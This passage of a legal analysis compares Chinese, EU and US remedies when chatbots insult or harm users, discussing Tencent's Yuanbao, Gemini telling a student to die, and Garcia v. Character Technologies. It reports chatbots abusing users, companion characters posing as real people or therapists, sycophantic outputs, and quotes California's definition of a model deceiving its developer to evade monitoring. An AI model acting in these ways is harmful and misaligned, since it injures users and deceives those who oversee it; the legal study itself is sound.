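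### The debate over strict liability

Xiao Wan, a senior judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, defends the fault rule by arguing that a chatbot composes each answer afresh, whereas a traditional product has fixed functions and fairly predictable risks. She also argues that a fault standard can change with the technology. A safeguard that only a few companies can afford today may become normal practice in two years, and a provider that still lacks it will be careless. Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, adds that calling AI "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and prefers a fault rule because it lets courts examine what each party did.

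The argument about unpredictability is weaker than it looks, because a provider can estimate how many replies will be abusive even though it cannot tell which ones. The service in the earlier example, with one abusive reply in 100,000, could expect about 500 a day. Businesses routinely budget or insure for losses they can predict only in total. Strict liability would make the provider bear those losses, and would give it a reason to reduce the rate of abusive replies even where the rest of the industry does nothing.

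In earlier work Xu supported liability without fault, but he would keep compensation low, because each output usually reaches few people and does limited damage. Courts have so far awarded modest sums even where the loss is commercial. In one case Xu discusses, a copyright owner received 10,000 yuan, including costs, after an AI service generated images of Ultraman. For violations of personality rights, Xu proposes fixed statutory damages, so victims would not have to calculate a loss that is almost impossible to measure.

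When China's personal information law was being drafted, some people suggested compensation of 500 to 1,000 yuan for each victim of a data violation. The legislature rejected the idea because a large leak could ruin a company. Xu thinks this danger is smaller with chatbots, since mass violations are rare and few victims sue. Jianghan would receive 500 yuan at the lower figure. If all 500 users insulted in a day claimed that amount, the provider would owe 250,000 yuan a day, or about 91 million yuan a year. A company like Tencent could pay that, but a start-up with the same fault rate and a popular free app might not survive it.

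A fixed payment would also encourage people to provoke chatbots for the money, and providers to make their models refuse any request that might lead to an argument. Limiting the payment to serious, unprovoked abuse would reduce both problems. It would also probably exclude Jianghan's two insults.

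## The same failure under EU law

No EU law expressly forbids chatbots from insulting users, and no known EU ruling covers a case like Jianghan's. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, sorts systems by the risks of their intended use, and most of its duties apply to the riskier ones. An insulted or injured user often has more recourse under EU laws on consumer contracts, defective products and personal data than under the AI Act.

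Suppose Tencent offered Yuanbao in Austria, and in December 2026 the chatbot told a user there to "get lost" while he was fixing emoji code. The AI Act would apply because it covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In a second version of the case, the user develops depression after the abuse, is diagnosed by a doctor and cannot work for two months.

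### Why a general chatbot is usually not high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the administration of justice. Answering questions and fixing code fall into neither category. Liang's university enquiry comes closer, because Annex III includes systems that determine admission to education, but a chatbot that describes a campus does not determine admission.

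The high-risk requirements are the part of the Act best suited to erratic behaviour. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes them as addressing "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness or accuracy, among other risks. They do not cover ordinary assistants, but China requires every public chatbot provider to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, whatever the chatbot is for.

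The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. In early December 2026 the position is as follows:

| AI Act provision | Applies from | Covers a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Only if it runs on such a model |
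| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems | Yes |
| Right to complain (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Registration (Article 49) and incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but both depend on the postponed high-risk classification | No |
| High-risk classification and requirements | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | No |

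### Manipulation and transparency

*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban on harmful manipulation to apply. Someone must market or use an AI system; the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour; and they must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

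Yuanbao's insult fails the second and third conditions because it did not trick the user or steer him into a decision. The user with depression can show significant harm, but his claim fails the same two conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban is meant to protect people's ability to make their own decisions. The ban is therefore a poor fit for a remark that only hurts someone, even if the hurt is severe.

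A false promise fits the ban better. Liang, who sued over a chatbot's promise of compensation, could argue that the ban covers distortion whether or not it was intended. The provider could reply that "purposefully" implies a designed technique, not a random error, and that the cost of a small lawsuit is not significant harm. A companion chatbot designed to make users feel guilty about leaving would be a stronger case. China's 2026 Companion Measures forbid obstructing a user's exit and do not require proof of significant harm.

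Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have adequate safeguards and correct any misuse that it observes or others report. This is similar to China's duty to correct a model after finding illegal content, but the EU rule does not cover insults.

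Article 50 requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The aim is to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Such a notice would not have ended the suspicion that an irritated Tencent employee wrote the January replies, because it does not show who wrote a particular message. Article 50 also requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images. This mark would let software identify the New Year card as AI-made, but it would not remove the obscenity.

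### When an insult becomes a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

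The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. The insult would count as a malfunction by Tencent's account, but it would not be a serious incident because the user suffered none of the listed harms.

The depression would probably count as serious harm to health. The draft guidance includes a serious psychological disease if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, and two months off work should meet that test. Causation is harder to establish. Under the draft, a malfunction is causal if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. Two rude replies are unlikely to be the sole cause of depression, but they could contribute to it in someone who was already unwell.

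A user might also rely on fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity. Under the draft, this part of the definition covers only breaches that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale". Its examples are discriminatory recruitment, discriminatory credit scoring and biometric systems that frequently misidentify people of different ethnic backgrounds. One insult would not qualify. A fault that made a chatbot insult 500 people a day might be large enough in scale, but the user would still have to identify an obligation in EU law that the insults breached.

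Before the draft guidance appeared, Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, criticised the Act for being vague about seriousness and questioned whether member states would interpret it uniformly. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the undefined terms. The draft answers part of this criticism by including psychological illness, but no final version is known, although the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025.

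Only providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents under *Article 73*, the European Commission's online text of the amended provision. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if it involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. They must then investigate and take corrective action, and may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

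Tencent would therefore not have to report either version of the Austrian case under Article 73. Chinese law also requires a report when a provider discovers illegal content, even if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU duty depends on harm, whether or not the words were lawful. If a polite but wrong answer from a high-risk system led to a death, it could be reportable in the EU but might not be in China.

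### Incident reports for the most capable models

Article 55 is the only AI Act provision that could require a report about a general chatbot today. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only begin enforcing them a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

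It is unclear whether the model behind Yuanbao would qualify. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. In a statement accompanying the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, which covers incidents, its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties.

If the model did qualify and Tencent followed the code, Tencent would have to report the user's depression, because the code expressly includes mental harm. It would send a first report within 15 days of learning of its model's involvement, update it at least every four weeks, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report would include the chain of events, the relevant inputs and outputs, and an analysis of the root cause. That is far more detail than the phrase "low-probability anomaly" provides, but the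 report would go to the authorities, and the code doesn't entitle the user to a copy.

Signatories to the code also look for harm by reviewing social media posts and incident databases, and they tell users about any direct reporting channels. Their review would cover a post like Jianghan's. China's 2023 Interim Measures, by contrast, do not define when a provider has "discovered" a problem.

Providers do not have to report an insult that does no serious harm. If a chatbot abuses a suicidal user who then comes to no harm, this would be a near miss under the code, which providers report only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident.

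### Complaints and the EU database

RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* quotes Article 85, which allows anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the authority that supervises the system. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance. Article 85 sets no deadline for a decision and provides no compensation.

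The right authority for a complaint depends on who built the model. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. The Austrian user would complain to the AI Office if Yuanbao ran on Tencent's own model, and normally to a national authority if it ran on another company's.

The AI Office takes complaints through a web form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Users must give their name and contact details, the country and a detailed description of the infringement. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that they do not need a professional connection to the provider.

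He would struggle to name an infringement, because the insult breaches neither Article 5 nor Article 50. The form also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build on someone else's model can complain about those articles. The user therefore cannot use either channel to complain that a provider failed to report his depression under Article 55, although he can tell the provider or the authorities about the incident.

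In response to a well-founded complaint, the AI Office can inspect the provider's premises, demand access to the AI system, order the provider to keep documents and make its promises to improve legally binding. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* puts the maximum fine for most infringements at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The office must also publish its decisions and name the parties, whereas a Chinese regulatory interview may leave no public record.

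For a mere insult, though, China's complaint rules are more useful, because the provider must answer a complaint even if the chatbot broke no law. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for general chatbots.

Users will not be able to look up a chatbot's past failures in the EU database either. Under Articles 49 and 71, it covers high-risk systems from Annex III and systems in the same areas that their providers consider exempt, so an ordinary assistant will not appear in it. China's list of filed services includes general chatbots but does not record their faults.

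### Contract remedies for a faulty assistant

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) gives consumers rights when a digital service does not meet the contract or the standard they can reasonably expect, even if the provider was not careless. It covers paid services and also many free ones, if the consumer provides personal data that the company uses for more than delivering the service or meeting legal requirements. A free Yuanbao account could qualify if, for example, Tencent used the conversations for advertising. The user must be acting mainly for private purposes, so a hobby project qualifies more easily than work for an employer.

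A service must be fit for the normal uses of its type and have the qualities that are normal for that type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Basic courtesy is arguably one of those qualities. The provider could answer that every chatbot occasionally misbehaves, so a very rare insult is normal. That argument is fairly strong for two insulting replies, but weak for an assistant that keeps abusing its user or spends a week refusing to write code.

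A general warning in the user agreement would protect the provider less than it might in China. The provider may fall below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic is affected and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A line in the small print such as "Answers may contain errors" does not meet these conditions, though it can still influence what a reasonable person expects of a chatbot.

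The burden of proof also favours the user. If a fault appears during a continuous service, the provider has to show that the service met the required standard. The user must help find out whether his device caused the problem, but he does not need Tencent's logs to begin a claim.

The provider must first bring the service up to standard free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the user, unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If it fails, a paying user can claim a price reduction, or end the contract if the fault is more than minor. Someone using a free service can in practice just delete the app, but also has the right to end the contract, even over a minor fault.

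The sums are as small as they would be in China, about €0.67 for a day's failure on a €20 monthly subscription. After a single insult, the provider can argue that the next polite reply restored the service. The directive leaves damages for other losses, such as a missed deadline, to national law.

### Product liability and psychological harm

The relevant law for the user with depression is the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. In Liang's case, by contrast, the Hangzhou court treated the chatbot as a service and required proof of fault.

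The claim could depend on when the chatbot was placed on the market. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. It does not mention software, and whether it covers software has long been disputed. A chatbot already on sale in November 2026 would normally stay under the old rules. However, the new directive's introduction treats a substantial modification through a software update as a new release, so replacing the model after 9 December could bring the chatbot under the new rules.

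The claim also depends on the national law that transposes the directive. If a country misses the deadline, its residents cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The directive compensates personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Diagnosed depression that requires treatment should qualify. Humiliation, anger and a bad night's sleep do not, so the original insult gives its target no claim. Missing a university application would not count either, because the directive excludes purely economic loss.

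The user must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Two contemptuous replies probably do not make a coding assistant unsafe, but weeks of degrading abuse might, and so might a reply telling a suicidal person that nobody cares whether they live.

Two rules make this easier to prove than it would be in China. Once the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the user shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Unprovoked abuse in an ordinary coding session looks like an obvious malfunction, but this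 presumption does not help prove that the abuse caused the illness, which is the hardest part of the case.

A provider's best defence may be that its chatbot's answers are information, not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a reader injured her foot by following an Austrian newspaper column that gave the wrong time for leaving grated horseradish on the skin. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. The user could reply that the defect is in the software that generates the answers, and the directive does cover software. The user's argument seems stronger when the abuse is random, since nobody wrote the insult as information for readers, but courts have yet to decide the point.

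### False statements about a person

If a chatbot makes false claims about someone, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may offer a more direct remedy. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and lets people ask for a copy of their data and ask for errors to be corrected or deleted. The company normally has one month to respond. The Digital Omnibus left these rights in place.

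The privacy group noyb has tested this approach. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth, and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the data. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. A provider can filter out such an answer, but whether filtering satisfies the GDPR is disputed.

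Under the GDPR, a person can complain about inaccurate data concerning them even if only they have seen it, whereas a Chinese reputation claim, as Cheng Xiao understands it, requires that someone else has seen the content. The data protection authority must report on the complaint's progress or outcome, and the complainant can go to court if it has not done so within three months. Article 85 of the AI Act gives complainants no such protection.

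The GDPR fits Jianghan's case less well. "Get lost" contains no information about him, but Yuanbao also wrote that he wasted other people's time every day. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that opinions about a person can be personal data, so this remark might qualify. He would find it harder to show that such a vague criticism is inaccurate in the legal sense.

He could claim compensation under the GDPR only if Tencent had breached it by mishandling his data and he had suffered damage as a result. The chatbot's rudeness alone would not be enough. Unlike Article 1183 of China's Civil Code, the GDPR does not require the damage to be serious, because the Court of Justice rejected a minimum threshold for non-material harm in 2023.

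### Chatbots inside large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that the Commission has formally designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land lists Instagram, TikTok, Google Search and Bing among them. A chatbot built into one of these services falls under that service's risk assessment.

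The assessment must cover effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The company must reduce the risks it finds and pay for independent audits. These duties could cover a repeat of the "Sydney" episode in Bing. In May 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents on the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including false answers. The Commission was concerned about the effect on elections, not the chatbot's treatment of individual users.

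The DSA requires the company to manage risks across the service, so one insult would rarely show a breach. A user can complain to the national Digital Services Coordinator and claim compensation for damage from a breach, but would need evidence of a wider failure, such as repeated abuse that the company left out of its risk assessment. China's complaint rules, by contrast, apply to chatbots of any size.

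The DSA is a weaker fit for a stand-alone chatbot. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer (2023) argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that the DSA was designed for content that users post, not for text that a company's model generates. They proposed extending some of its tools to generative AI, including the procedure for reporting illegal content. That would help someone a chatbot had defamed more than someone it had lawfully insulted.

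### The dispute over non-physical harm

Sandra Wachter (2024), a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* that the EU's liability rules focus on material harm and neglect immaterial and financial harm, including harm from false answers. The loss that Liang claimed is an example.

With Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, Wachter also examined false answers in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They found that existing duties to tell the truth mostly apply only to particular professions, sectors and institutions. They proposed a legal duty for providers to reduce "careless speech", meaning confident answers that contain errors, leave out important context or hide uncertainty. This duty would cover Liang's enquiry even though he could not prove any loss, but not "get lost", which is offensive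 but not false.

Recital 170, in the introduction to the AI Act, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. On this view, the AI Act regulates companies and did not need its own compensation rules, because other laws protect individuals.

That answer is convincing for the user with depression, because the new Product Liability Directive covers his illness and helps him obtain evidence. It is less convincing for the user who was only insulted. His contract remedy is worth less than a euro, and the other EU laws apply only if there is an illness, a data breach in the legal sense, or a failure across a large platform.

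The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims by making it easier, in national damages cases, to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to link a provider's fault to an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect the EU's institutions to agree on it. Critics say the withdrawal leaves a gap, while opponents of the proposal argued that it would add to companies' costs and duplicate the new product liability rules. It would have duplicated them for some physical and psychological injuries, but the product liability rules do not cover insults to dignity or purely financial loss.

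Each country's own law still governs those claims. In Germany, for example, courts award money for a violation of personality rights only if the violation is serious and no other remedy is adequate. Two rude replies about emoji code would probably fail that test, especially after an apology.

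## The same failure under US law

The United States has no federal AI statute like the EU's AI Act, and no known US law forbids a general-purpose chatbot from insulting an adult. A user has to rely on consumer protection law, a few state chatbot laws, or a lawsuit. Suppose the Austrian user lived in California, with the same two versions of his case, the insult alone and the insult followed by depression.

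### Gemini's message to a student

The best-known US example is far harsher than anything Yuanbao wrote. In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it told him, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It called him a burden on society and asked him to die, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. His sister, who was with him, said the message could have pushed someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge".

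Google replied that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this response broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. Like Tencent a year later, it promised a fix but did not explain the cause.

There is no known lawsuit or official action over the message. The student had a bad fright but no reported illness or financial loss, and most US remedies require one or the other.

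### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The law does not mention chatbots, but it covers the companies that sell them.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The Californian user could not have avoided the insult, because nothing in his coding session suggested it was coming, and the abuse benefited nobody. Substantial injury is harder to show, because the FTC wrote in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that such injury usually involves money, health or safety, and that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Under the statement, a small harm can count as substantial if it affects many people, but that probably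 does not help 500 users whose only injury is hurt feelings.

The user with depression has suffered an injury to his health. The FTC would still need evidence that Yuanbao's behaviour caused the illness or was likely to cause similar ones, and it would be more likely to act on a pattern of cases than on a single one.

A practice is deceptive if a company misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A chatbot's insult is therefore evidence of deception only if it shows that the company's claims about its product were misleading. CBS News reported, for example, that Google says Gemini's filters prevent disrespectful discussions. If a company advertised such filters while its own logs recorded regular abuse, the FTC would have a plausible case. A single failure would not prove much, since a filter can work well without being perfect.

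### The FTC's inquiries in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies evaluated safety, limited harm to children and teenagers, and told users and parents about the risks. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

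The 2026 investigation is closer to enforcement. It became public on 30 September amid scrutiny of undisclosed AI security incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, as Axios first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

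By asking for marketing material along with incident records, the FTC can compare what a company promised with what its models did. Neither inquiry is about rudeness, but a deception case over an abusive chatbot would need the same comparison. Chinese officials can demand technical information too, but if the FTC brings a case, its complaint and any order normally become public.

The FTC does much less for an individual. It accepts reports from consumers but does not settle their disputes, and a user cannot sue under the federal law. Unlike China, the United States has no rule that requires general chatbot providers to answer complaints. The FTC also normally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

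### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Because Congress has passed so little on AI, the states have written most of the specific rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override conflicting state rules, except child safety protections.

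An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. By May 2026, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). As of early December 2026, no federal statute is known to have overridden the California, New York or Illinois laws relevant to behavioural failures.

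### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Two state laws, California's SB 243 and Article 47 of New York's General Business Law, regulate companion chatbots. Unlike China's 2026 Companion Measures, neither bans verbal abuse.

| | California SB 243 | New York companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Scope | Human-like chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters |
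| Main exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance | Customer service, and tools designed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance |
| Self-harm | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users at risk to crisis services | A protocol to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a referral to crisis services |
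| Notices | Tell users it is AI if they could reasonably think otherwise; remind known minors every three hours | Tell users it is not human at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Who can enforce it | An injured user, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

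California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may cover a general assistant. Yuanbao can hold a friendly conversation, and people do not use it "only" for technical help. New York's three-feature test is harder to meet, because an ordinary assistant rarely asks unprompted questions about a user's feelings.

Even if SB 243 covered Yuanbao, the coding insult would not violate it. Gemini's message is a closer case, because a request that someone die is arguably suicide content, which the Californian protocol must aim to prevent. But the operator's duty is to maintain a protocol, and one message getting past it does not prove that the protocol was missing or inadequate. New York's protocol responds to what the user writes, so it would not have applied to a student who had said nothing about self-harm.

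Under SB 243, a user who shows a violation and a resulting injury can sue and recover at least $1,000 without calculating the loss, whereas Chinese law sets no minimum for a harmful chatbot reply. The user with depression would have a good claim if he had told a companion chatbot that he was suicidal and its operator had no protocol for responding. His claim would be weak if insults alone had caused his illness.

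The yearly report will not reveal much about hostility either, because operators do not have to count abusive replies. They must report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for suicidal thoughts.

### Why the frontier AI laws do not cover rudeness

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most powerful models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The law has four kinds:

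- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

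A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in certain ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Neither version of the Californian case meets these definitions. The insult injured nobody physically, even if it could be called a loss of control because Tencent did not want Yuanbao to write it. Depression is a serious illness, but not a bodily injury in the ordinary sense. If Gemini's message had led to a death, the third category would arguably apply, because it does not require 50 victims. Even then, "loss of control" more naturally describes a model that acts outside its developer's oversight than one that writes a cruel message.

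Under SB 53, developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. New York amended the act to follow California's definitions closely, so rudeness falls outside it for the same reasons. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law for large frontier developers and is also due to take effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

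China's rules apply to less severe failures than the three US laws do. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures can require a report about a single illegal answer that injured nobody, while the US laws do not cover ordinary bad answers. None of them gives an insulted user a right to compensation.

### Pressure from state attorneys general

State attorneys general, who enforce state consumer laws, have taken more interest in how chatbots behave. In December 2025 around 40 of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "sycophantic" for answers that flatter a user or endorse harmful beliefs, and "delusional" for false or misleading answers, including those that make a chatbot seem human.

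They asked the companies to test models for flattering or delusional outputs before release, allow independent audits, publish how they respond to incidents and notify users who had received harmful answers. These measures would suit a behavioural failure better than the frontier laws do, but an insult is neither flattering nor delusional. The letter was not binding, though they warned the companies in it that existing state laws might apply.

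Some of the states have since sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate suits that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also dispute its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and treat the sycophancy of some models as a way to manipulate users and build dependence.

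These suits include bad tax advice among the harms, so a state might use the same theory against a company whose chatbot gives false information about a university. It could also use the theory against a company that calls its assistant respectful while knowing that it abuses people. But the examples in the October suits mostly involve violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and delusions, and courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

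A user can complain to their state attorney general, and some offices try to mediate. This is the closest US equivalent to China's 12315 route, though the procedure and deadlines vary by state.

### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

The most detailed US ruling concerns Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to several of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that the app caused the death.

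The defendants argued that product liability could not apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but Garcia also complained about design choices, such as the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from such design defects rather than from the ideas its characters expressed.

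This test makes the Californian user's case difficult, because the wording of a reply hurt him. He would need to show that a design fault let the reply through, for example that Tencent had no filter for abuse in the model's own answers or never tested long sessions with a dissatisfied user. Garcia succeeded with a similar argument. The court accepted that the conversations had harmed her son, but reasoned that design defects had made them possible.

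Dai and colleagues place *Garcia* in a wider trend towards judging software by how it functions. Other courts need not follow the ruling, since it is one trial judge's reading of Florida law. It still differs sharply from the Hangzhou court's decision in Liang's case. The EU's new directive avoids much of the argument over whether software is a product by explicitly listing it as one.

Garcia could also sue for negligence. The court held that a company may owe a duty of care if it releases something that creates a foreseeable risk and it can control that risk. Her claim under Florida's deceptive practices law could also proceed, because some characters insisted they were real people and others presented themselves as licensed therapists.

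### The claim that looks most like an insult

The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed in *Garcia*, although it is the one an insulted user would most naturally bring. It requires intentional or reckless conduct that is extreme and outrageous and causes severe distress. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that outrageous conduct typically involves offensive physical contact, and that all of Sewell's interactions took place through electronic devices. It added that the conduct was directed at him, not at his mother.

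The second reason would not affect a user who sued over abuse he received himself. The first would be a serious obstacle in Florida, whatever the chatbot wrote. Not all other states emphasise physical contact, but the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of US common law that courts often follow, excludes liability for "mere insults" and indignities.

"Get lost" would fail that test almost anywhere. Gemini's message is more likely to count as outrageous, particularly if the reader was known to be vulnerable. The student would still have had to prove severe distress and at least recklessness by Google. A company is probably not reckless if it has just discovered a rare fault, but it may be if it ignores repeated reports of that fault. Chinese law sets a similar threshold for awarding money, but a user there can also base a claim on dignity and ask for an apology.

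### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through civil lawsuits. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred Garcia's whole case because users have a right to receive what the characters say.

The court agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but it was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The deciding issue was whether anyone had made an expressive choice. A company that programs software to delete posts with a certain opinion has chosen a message, but it is less clear that any person has done so when the wording is generated by a language model rather than set by a programmer.

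Free speech advocates think the court was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that putting words together to convey an intelligible message is the essence of speech, whatever technology produces the message. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that denying protection would deter companies from developing generative AI.

Their concern is reasonable for political or literary output but weaker for a random insult. Tencent called the January replies an "anomaly" and Google called Gemini's message "non-sensical", so neither company could easily claim it had chosen to express those words. Users do have an interest in receiving ideas, but the user who wants to sue did not want the message.

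If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, a US version of China's ban on verbal abuse by AI companions would be much harder to defend than a duty to tell users that they are talking to AI.

The *Garcia* case will not resolve whether the app was a product or its output was speech, because no appeal court ruled on either question. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle several families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

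### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

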